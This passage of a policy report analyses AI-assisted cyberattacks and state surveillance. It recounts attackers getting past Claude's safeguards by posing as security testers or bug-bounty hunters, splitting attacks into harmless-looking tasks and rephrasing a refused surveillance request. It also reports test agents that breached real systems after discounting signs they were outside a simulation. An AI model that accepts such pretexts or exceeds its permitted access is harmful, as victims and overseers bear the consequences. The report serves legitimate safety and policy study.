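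Hall's own examples suggest that his conclusion that models can't evaluate the systems they help to build is only partly true. Opus 4.6 once made the requested change but flagged a significant concern about the code, and another time refused to improve software for identifying and disrupting dissidents. The model evidently understood what the code was for, at least in those cases. Hall could find out how often models understand the code by asking each one, after it has made an edit, what the software does. A correct answer would mean that the model had the information but didn't treat it as a reason to stop. Training would then need to change what models do with such information, because helping them to understand code better would make little difference.

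It is also unclear how much harm a single edit does. A programmer could fix the same bug without AI, perhaps in an hour. The danger is greater when a coding agent makes thousands of such edits, because a government could then build a surveillance system without finding many programmers willing to work on it. Hall tested small edits but did not test whether a model would keep working on such a project for weeks.

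Language models scored the responses, and no model scored its own. Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human judgements. A response counted as resistance only if it scored at least four out of five, which required the model to refuse or meaningfully resist the harmful part. A model that voiced a concern but did the work could therefore still count as complying.

### How Anthropic adopted the test

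According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic later began to train and evaluate its models with Hall's Dictatorship Eval under the name "Undermining liberal democracy". Hall reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed improvement on the eval and that Mythos appeared to do better still, but gives no figures.

In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the measure more cautiously as "inspired by" Hall's test. The measure covers help with coups, election tampering and politically motivated government surveillance, censorship or intimidation. It is one of several dozen scores from an automated audit. One model probes the tested model in about 4,100 sessions, and another judges the results. Anthropic charts the scores and warns that many of the absolute values are hard to interpret.

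The judge scores every session on every measure, even when the session has nothing to do with it, so a large change in a few relevant sessions barely affects the overall average. Suppose one session in 50 concerns threats to democracy. If a model's average score on those sessions got worse by five points on a scale that goes up to ten, its overall average would rise by only 0.1. A model could therefore become much more willing to help with political surveillance without an obvious change in the published score. Reporting the relevant sessions separately would solve this.

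Training on a test also makes the test less informative, because a model can learn to handle the test's scenarios without becoming more careful elsewhere. Hall wants new scenarios that developers keep secret from their models until the evaluation, and he wants Google and OpenAI to use the test too. He acknowledges that no test of the public model can show what the head of an AI company, or an official with special access, could get a different version to do.

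The same audit found that Mythos 5.1 more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it could not check than Opus 5 did. This may matter more for surveillance, because police officers, private investigators and employers can all claim a right to monitor someone, and so can a stalker who pretends to be one of them.

### Whether models should refuse

Hall sets out two views of what models should do. On one view, AI needs good values because it will do more and more of people's work, and without them it will become a tool for bad actors and might even turn harmful by itself. Developers should therefore look for authoritarian tendencies and train them out. On the other view, AI is a normal technology, and its users are responsible for what they do with it. An official who asks for help with "citizen engagement scoring" might be improving a public service or building a system of repression,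 and the model can't distinguish the two. If models refused to help with anything that someone could misuse, they would be useless for most government work, and private companies would be overruling elected governments.

Hall thinks both views are partly right. He proposes giving models a better understanding of the systems they work on, and letting laws, contracts and democratic institutions determine when that understanding should lead them to refuse.

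The argument about overruling elected governments is strongest when courts and a legislature can check what the government does. It has little force when the user is a stalker or a ruler who controls the courts, but a model usually can't tell these users apart. A possible compromise is for the model to do the work but state its concerns, as Opus 4.6 did. This could alert a programmer who hadn't realised what the software was for, but it wouldn't stop the person who commissioned it.

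Refusals can also serve a repressive state. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with requests that were identical except for the country they concerned. Models developed in China were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people to act together, even peacefully and in support of the government. The experiment can't establish that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, because the models also differ in their training data and design. But it shows that a high refusal rate isn't necessarily a sign of safety, since refusing to help people organise protects the government rather than the citizens whom surveillance safeguards are meant to protect.

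### Applying the cyber approach to surveillance

Anthropic's cyber safeguards rely on conditions that surveillance doesn't meet. Passing a blocked request to a weaker model works because the weaker model is worse at hacking. Doing the same for surveillance requests would achieve much less, because older and smaller models can also summarise messages and compare profiles. Open-weight models were also among the best in Wen and Li's experiment, so if one company refuses an operator, the operator can switch to an open-weight model and lose little.

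Vetting users also works less well for surveillance than for cyberattacks. Checking a security company's identity helps because criminals usually can't pass as an established firm. Police forces and intelligence agencies can prove their identity just as easily, but they are among the users whose surveillance people have most reason to fear. Anthropic would have to judge what an agency intended to do and whether anyone could hold it to account, which is much harder than checking who it is.

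Finally, innocent people blocked by a surveillance filter would be harder to exempt than those blocked by a cyber filter. Many of the people a cyber filter wrongly blocks work in security and can apply for wider access, but people with a good reason to look someone up don't share a profession. They include journalists, landlords and anyone who has lost touch with a friend. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about a named person is a stalker, and that a classifier stops 90% of the stalkers and wrongly blocks 5% of everyone else. It would block about 55 innocent people for each stalker it stops.

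The number of people an account looks up might be a better sign of misuse than the wording of any one request. Someone checking a prospective tenant looks up one person, while someone trying to unmask a forum's members looks up hundreds. A developer could allow single searches and investigate accounts that run many, which would at least make mass surveillance harder. This would not protect people from stalkers, who need to find only one person, and the developer could not monitor a government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

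## Observed cyberattacks that used AI

Most evidence of AI-enabled cyberattacks outside tests comes from AI developers that caught people misusing their models and from security companies that investigated break-ins. Public counts of software flaws are broader, but they don't record whether an attacker used AI.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

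The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from looking for flaws to sorting stolen data, while humans chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

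If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, each of them can handle five to ten times as much. This is consistent with an estimate by Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, that the campaign would have taken about ten people without AI. But neither figure includes the work of building the software that directed Claude. In CyberScoop's *China's ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein called this the hardest part. A group has to build such software only once, so the effort is most worthwhile in large campaigns.

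Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) suggests that this may explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. That is hard to confirm, because the targets were mostly large organisations and there is no published success rate for a similar campaign without AI.

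Several outside experts doubted how much the disclosure proved. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have broken into their systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ones ordinary tools could have done just as well.

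Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, a closely monitored American model, when they could have used a private one. She suggested they wanted to be noticed. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work than the models they could run themselves.

### The breach of Mexican government systems

The evidence is better for a series of break-ins at nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, because Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the attacker's records, including long conversations with Claude. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) contrasts these records with the disputed disclosure of 2025. It reports that the attacker's 1,088 prompts led the AI to execute 5,317 commands. That is about five commands per prompt, so a person was still directing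 the work fairly closely.

Claude generated and carried out about 75% of the remote hacking in an attack on the Mexican government, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. But Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the attacker got into several of the organisations manually. Some of the thefts might therefore have happened without AI, though probably more slowly.

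Claude's refusals delayed the attacker but did not stop the campaign. The attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. When the attacker asked Claude to delete records of the activity, Claude objected that in a legitimate bug bounty "you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker got past the safeguards in about 40 minutes, though Claude still refused some later requests. Anthropic banned the accounts and said that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had probes that could disrupt such misuse.

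OpenAI and Gambit give different accounts of ChatGPT's part in the breach. OpenAI said its tools refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. Gambit said the attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to turn data from 305 servers into 2,597 reports. Both accounts could be true if the model refused to help with hacking but summarised stolen documents as it would any other text.

The size of the theft is also uncertain. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker took 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the total must include duplicates, companies or people who have died. The national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced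 $61 million in funding, which gave it a reason to make the case sound dramatic.

A second company has confirmed part of Gambit's account. Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial equipment, examined more than 350 of the recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker asked Claude to explore the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey. Within hours, Claude had identified a server connected to the systems that control the water equipment and recognised its importance. Claude then tried to log in to the server but failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

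Dragos concludes that AI made the attack faster but added no new capabilities, because all the methods were already public. AI gave this attacker no capabilities that were new to attackers in general, but it did give them capabilities they had seemed to lack, since they had shown no knowledge of industrial systems and apparently hadn't planned to target them. In Rodriguez and colleagues' terms, Claude gave the attacker both capability uplift and throughput uplift.

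### Cases from the 2026 threat reports

By 2026, many kinds of attackers were working in similar ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Attacker | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Took email from diplomats, officials and drone manufacturers |
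| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Took data on about 200 customers of a single software provider |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, mostly linked to European politics | Got into at least 14 |
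| Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies in four days | Failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |

The lone activist is the clearest example of what AI can do for someone without a team. Anthropic says campaigns of this size would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The activist also built a search engine that let anyone look up people affiliated with a political movement, so the break-ins supported surveillance too.

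The Russian-speaking group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rework the malware until they didn't. Detection used to slow attackers down because they had to build new tools, but automation removes much of that delay. Irregular found GPT-6 Astra no better than its predecessor at evading detection, but an attacker who can test malware privately doesn't need to succeed on the first attempt. Microsoft published its own account of one of the group's methods in July 2026, so Anthropic isn't the only source for this case.

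Humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic also notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so the amount of automation is a poor guide to the amount of harm. The basic methods were familiar, including using stolen passwords and breaking into devices whose owners hadn't installed updates. In February 2026, Amazon's researchers reported that a small group had also used familiar methods, along with widely available AI tools, to break into more than 600 firewall devices.

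None of the hacking cases involved Claude Fable or Claude Mythos. This may mean that the safeguards on those models work, as Anthropic believes, but Anthropic can only report the misuse it finds.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these attackers were still using AI to prepare for attacks. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move through a victim's network.

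Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the help Claude gave, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, and they included only accounts for which they had enough detail. The score also measures how worrying an account looks, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean its user did more damage.

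Attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. This supports the argument that AI makes skill less of a limit on attackers, though Anthropic had to judge their skill from what they did on its service.

### Attacks that developers can't see

Anthropic and OpenAI can see how people use their own models, but not attacks that use open-weight models on private computers. If Saade is right that careful state hackers would prefer private models, the published cases overrepresent attackers who were careless or didn't mind being caught.

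Developers can also mistake attackers for customers. The French-speaking activist used stolen API keys for a month. These are the codes that let a customer's software use Claude, so the traffic seemed to come from the keys' owners. In the Mexican case, outside researchers found the attacker's records and contacted the developers.

AI developers also choose which cases to publish. They have reasons to report those that show their vigilance and their models' abilities, and to withhold embarrassing ones. Victims may prefer not to disclose an attack, and some may not know that anyone has broken in.

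Developers could use overlaps between their records to estimate how many attacks they miss. Suppose that Anthropic knew of 40 campaigns and Microsoft of 30, and that 12 were on both lists. Anthropic would then have found 12 of Microsoft's 30 campaigns, or 40%. This suggests that Anthropic's 40 campaigns are about 40% of the total, which would be about 100. The method works only if campaigns found by one company are no more likely than others to be found by the other. The total would still exclude campaigns that neither company could ever detect. Without such an estimate, the threat reports can show that a type of attack happens, but not how common it is.

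### Intrusions without a malicious user

In several 2026 incidents, AI agents broke into real systems although nobody had asked them to attack a real victim. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four that occurred during tests of Claude's hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models access to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that they were not in a simulation.

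In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Because these intrusions were accidents rather than misuse, better isolation of the test systems could have stopped them, but vetting users or banning accounts would not have.

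In both the test incidents and the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude accepted a false account of its situation, although the testers believed what they told it and the attackers were lying. A model that paid more attention to signs that a target was real would be safer in both situations.

### Flaws found and flaws exploited

Statistics on vulnerabilities cover far more organisations than the case reports do. Most come from the CVE system, a public catalogue of software flaws. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The website CVE.ICU counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

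VulnCheck also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. The share had been 2.7% in late 2023. VulnCheck calculates it by dividing the number of flaws that became known to be exploited in a given period, including flaws published earlier, by the number of flaws published in that period (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). In the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months to 495, while published flaws rose by 45%.

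Even if the share of published flaws known to be exploited stays the same, their number grows as more flaws are published. If the share was still 1.4% in mid-November and VulnCheck calculated it the same way, about 1,400 flaws became known to be exploited in the first ten and a half months of the year, compared with 495 in the first six. The share may also rise later, because evidence that attackers have used a flaw often appears months after the flaw is published.

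CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws among those published in 2025. That count excludes older flaws, so the difference between 1% and 1.4% is not evidence of an increase from the year before.

The data on how quickly attackers exploit software flaws are mixed. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in earlier years.

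The median could have fallen without attackers becoming any faster. When the number of new flaws grows quickly, recent flaws make up more of those available to attackers, so the typical exploited flaw will be newer. To separate the two effects, VulnCheck could track the flaws published each month and compare how many of them had been exploited after 30, 60 and 90 days.

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026) reported for The Record that Google counted 10,740 disclosures in August, up from 5,045 in January. Google also counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about two-thirds higher.

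Google's totals are much smaller than VulnCheck's because the two companies count differently. Google attributes the increase in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly using already disclosed flaws, and less to new zero-days. Its researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse a published patch than to search for an unknown flaw. If so, every patch also helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it.

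Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to discover. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.7% and 2.2%. The comparison covers only flaws that researchers found and disclosed. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it, so these figures are weak evidence of how much AI helps attackers.

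### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026).

News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, SC Media UK reported, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

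So attackers had a working method within five days of the repair. How much damage such a method can do depends on how many sites are still exposed. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable sites install a repair every 30 days. The share still exposed after *t* days is then

*2^(−t/30)*

which is 89% after five days, 16% after 80 days and 6% after 120 days. At this rate, the fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days would more than double the number of sites that a typical new exploit could reach. Website owners probably acted much faster in the PHP emergency, since it was in the news and some of them were willing to restrict their own sites. Most flaws get no such attention.

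The case supports both optimists and pessimists. AI helped researchers find two dangerous flaws, perhaps before any attacker had, and the maintainers fixed them. But disclosing the flaws also created an emergency for everyone who ran PHP.

### Whether defenders have gained more than attackers

Garrity argues that the dangers of AI-assisted vulnerability discovery have been overhyped, and that giving defenders better models is more likely to help them than attackers. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher made the same argument in July 2026. The evidence is that known exploitation grew much more slowly than discovery in the first half of 2026.

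However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the company's models to look for flaws in other people's software, and Anthropic publishes a ledger of the results. VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Only about 4% of these flaws were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since maintainers may have fixed some flaws without the ledger recording it. Other maintainers may have had little time to fix theirs.

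In Murphy and Stone's example of a program with 100 flaws, if the attacker and defender each find 95, only about five of the attacker's flaws can still be exploited. This assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If it repairs only half, about 50 can still be exploited, twice as many as when each side finds 50 and the defender repairs all of its 50. Better AI on both sides can therefore leave defenders worse off if repair doesn't keep up.

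Defenders can reduce the problem by choosing which flaws to repair first. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) recommends that they consider whether attackers are already using a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed, and how much the business depends on that system. A severity score alone isn't enough. If attackers use only one or two flaws in every hundred, repairing the right ones first could prevent most of the harm with a small part of the work, but defenders have to choose before they know which flaws attackers will use.

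Vulnerability statistics also leave out attacks that don't need a software flaw. Most of the intrusions by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates began with stolen credentials, and in one, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The statistics support the view that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers in finding flaws, but the case reports suggest that AI has helped attackers most in the other stages of an attack, where patches offer little protection.

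## Observed surveillance that uses AI

Cyberattack victims and the security companies they hire have a reason to look for intruders, and they sometimes publish what they find. Fewer people are in a position to detect and report surveillance. Most of the evidence of surveillance that uses language models comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic caught and banned. The evidence on face recognition and police databases is older and more varied, and includes leaked documents, official lists of systems, purchase records and a few statistical studies.

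### Building monitoring tools with ChatGPT

In February 2025, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users were probably in China. The users had written sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", a program meant to collect posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other sites and pick out calls to attend human rights demonstrations. They claimed that its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the US, Germany and the UK. OpenAI could not verify this claim.

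One of the accounts also used ChatGPT to correct the program's code, but the program didn't run on ChatGPT. The code mostly referred to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta that is small enough to run on a good home computer. The ban therefore took away the developers' programming assistant, but they still had whatever they had already built. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had deployed the program.

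OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes two similar later cases, in which users asked ChatGPT to help plan surveillance systems but not to do the monitoring. One user wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would look for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content. The other wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang.

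Other users asked ChatGPT to identify particular targets, such as whoever organised a petition in Mongolia and whoever funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government. It returned only public information, which answered neither question. OpenAI thought the users were individuals using ChatGPT for their work and saw no sign that whole institutions had adopted it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. Most of the operations were harassment and propaganda, but the reports also mentioned monitoring and profiling with open-weight models on local computers, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The user said the operations had 300 staff in one province. OpenAI couldn't confirm which models the staff used, but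 it found posts online that matched some of the operations.

The same user had asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

A partial refusal may achieve even less. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a request for a system that would collect posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out risk warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing the data but offered no ideas for collecting it. Collecting posts from websites is a common programming task with many public guides, so the omission probably didn't hinder the user much.

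### Claude as the analyst

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July that year. The people running these operations used the model for more of the work.

| Operator | What Claude did | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant for Mali's security authorities | Built software for intercepting communications | All of the country's mobile operators |
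| Chinese religious affairs office | Compiled dossiers on religious leaders and believers | Thousands of investigations a month |
| Police and state security users in China | Wrote daily reports and suggested whom to "control" | Ten private citizens named in one case |
| Probable contractor for Chinese state security | Profiled Uyghurs in Syria and drafted messages to recruit informers | Material from over 100 WhatsApp groups |
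| Two Iranian security units | Wrote surveillance software and analysed posts | 39 opposition accounts chosen for monitoring |
| Account linked to the surveillance company S2T | Sorted social media users by location, social group and politics | Still a pilot when Anthropic banned it |

According to Anthropic, the religious affairs office once needed many teams of analysts. One operator now seems to run much of the work. If that person produced 3,000 dossiers a month while working normal hours, each would get less than four minutes, which is too little time for anyone to check it. Claude invented passwords and discoveries in the 2025 espionage campaign, so some people may be in these files because of a model's mistake.

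Most of these operators could have done the same work without AI, but more slowly and with more staff. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein of Anthropic says that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target. Rodriguez and colleagues call this kind of gain "throughput uplift" when it occurs in cyberattacks.

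The operation in Syria is an exception because Claude supplied an ability that the operator lacked. The operator knew no Arabic. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. The operator looked for people who were short of money or had relatives in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could threaten.

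Claude refused some requests, including several for covert interrogation. It also refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased that request, Claude produced guidance that assigned ten named private citizens to categories such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In another case, Claude complied over many sessions without objecting. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" and says it is using the cases to improve them.

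None of the surveillance or hacking cases Anthropic describes involved its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Using a weaker model limits a surveillance office less than it limits hackers, because the office mostly needs help translating posts and filling in templates.

As in OpenAI's cases, operators can continue with other models after a ban. Claude helped to build the Malian platform but did not analyse the intercepted data. Axios reports that the government deployed the platform on its own computers with other models. Klein has also seen other operators move to open models when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble.

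Non-state groups also use AI for surveillance. People working for media outlets of an exiled Iranian opposition group collected data from more than 500 social media channels, then used it to profile people inside Iran and sort them by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. Anthropic classified the case as an influence operation because the aim was to tailor political messages, but the profiles would be very useful to the Iranian police if they leaked.

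In the two companies' reports, surveillance offices used AI to design tools in 2025 and handed the analysis over to it in 2026. Better models and coding agents could explain this apparent change, but the companies may also look for different things, and they choose which cases to publish, as they do with cyberattacks. Their misuse reports also leave out customers who have permission, so they would not cover the US military's use of Claude, which became the subject of a public dispute in 2026, however much surveillance it involved.

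### The police platform in Xinjiang

The best documented system of mass surveillance is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use to connect to the platform, and worked out from its code what the system collects and does. It published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

The platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records with what officers enter by hand in an app, including details as minor as a person's blood type and the colour of their car. It then looks for behaviour that the authorities consider suspicious, such as using a phone registered to someone else, consuming an unusual amount of electricity, or leaving one's home area without police permission. The app also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs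 for getting around censorship.

When the platform flags someone, an officer receives a task. The officer visits or stops the person, asks questions, may search their phone, and reports through the app whether the case needs further investigation. The app also lets supervisors see whether officers have completed their tasks.

The *China Cables*, leaked government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, show what could happen to people the platform flagged. According to one bulletin, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in a single week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and criminally detained another 706. Just over two thirds of the people listed were therefore detained within days or weeks.

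The officers were supposed to check each case, and in theory a second check can remove most of a screening system's false positives. In Xinjiang the officers' checks evidently removed few, because the authorities wanted large numbers of people in the camps. In describing the "autocrat's calibration dilemma", Anastasopoulos and Lian assume that rulers see wrongly flagged people as a problem. These figures suggest that the authorities in Xinjiang didn't, at least in 2017.

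It is less clear how much of this required AI. Hussain and Vincent cite reports that the platform continuously checks for signs of instability and that officials sometimes act on probabilistic results. But many of the rules that Human Rights Watch found were simple. For example, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, the system could prompt an officer to investigate. Machine learning contributed most by recognising faces and number plates. The system's interpretation of the data was crude, and the detentions depended on a very large police force. The platform used no language model. A platform that could also analyse the meaning of people's messages would need fewer crude rules, and the cases from 2025 and 2026 show Chinese police experimenting with such analysis.

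Other governments have had trouble building such systems. Russia plans a single national platform for video surveillance, but The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that by May 2026 only about 7% of the country's 15 million cameras were connected to AI, though that is still about a million cameras. The FSB, Russia's security service, also ordered a program that would read the news, identify opposition figures and forecast protests, but the contractor never finished it.

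### Face recognition and social media monitoring by US Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is easier to study than most security agencies because it publishes an inventory of its AI systems. The 2025 inventory lists 238 uses of AI, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Briefly's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*. The number of uses at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, nearly doubled in a year to 51.

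Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS rated 35 of the law enforcement uses as "high impact", meaning that the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The true number may be higher, since FedScoop found that DHS often used a procedure to exempt systems that the rules presume to be high-impact.

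The totals are a poor measure of surveillance because every system counts once, whether it is an underwater vehicle or Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers identify people by pointing a phone at them.

ICE and Customs and Border Protection have used Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records, since May 2025. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes the app as a way to confirm identities in the field, where officers have limited information and would otherwise have to search several systems. A leaked email suggests a broader purpose. It told officers to use the app "to identify people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025).

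Searching a whole database to identify a stranger is more error-prone than comparing two photos, especially if the database is large. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), a letter from campaign groups, cites a news report that the app's database holds 200 million images.

ICE has not measured how often the app is wrong. MeriTalk quotes DHS as saying that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models" behind it. The supplier may have submitted its software to NIST, but NIST's results on mugshots would be weak evidence of the app's accuracy on photos that officers take in the street. DHS's preliminary review concluded that the app required a privacy impact assessment, but the department's privacy officers then decided that existing documents, written for other systems, were sufficient. EPIC objects to that decision.

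Brookings' *How tech powers immigration enforcement* describes another DHS tool, SmartLINK, an app for people whom ICE allows to live at home during deportation proceedings. They photograph themselves, and the app checks their face and location. ICE's "Hurricane Score" estimates how likely someone is to stop reporting to the agency. Customs and Border Protection uses software called Babel to screen social media accounts for possible threats.

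ICE has agreed to pay Palantir $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a platform for managing deportations, according to Biometric Update's *Digital authoritarianism increasing as AI-enhanced surveillance reshapes federal policies under Trump*. Reason reports that ICE also has contracts worth at least $3.6 million with Clearview, a company that matches faces with photos from the internet and can return a name and social media profiles. Neither the contracts nor the inventory shows how many people the agencies have identified, or how many of those identifications were correct.

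### Employers and private individuals

Employers use monitoring software widely. The OECD surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). In the United States, 90% of the firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 79% in the four European countries surveyed and 40% in Japan. These figures include scheduling software, so they overstate surveillance. CNBC reported in 2024 that large American companies, including Walmart and Starbucks, used an AI program called Aware to analyse employees' messages for mood and misconduct.

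*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined 94 samples of workers. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and monitored workers were somewhat more stressed. Most of the studies concerned older technology, such as call recording, so AI that interprets conversations could have different effects.

There are documented cases of private individuals using AI for surveillance, but no good figures on how common it is. In 2020 the New York Times reported that the billionaire John Catsimatidis had used Clearview to identify a man he saw on a date with his daughter. Clearview was then offering its program to investors and potential customers as well as to the police. In 2024 two Harvard students connected camera glasses to a public face search engine and a language model, and showed that they could find strangers'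 names and home addresses within a couple of minutes. They did not release their program. Stalkers could build something similar, but many don't need to, because they already know their victim and can hide a cheap tracker in the victim's bag or car.

### Effects on protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that AI surveillance suppresses protest. It combines Chinese government contracts for face recognition with records of local unrest during the 2010s. After unrest, local governments bought more face recognition for their police.

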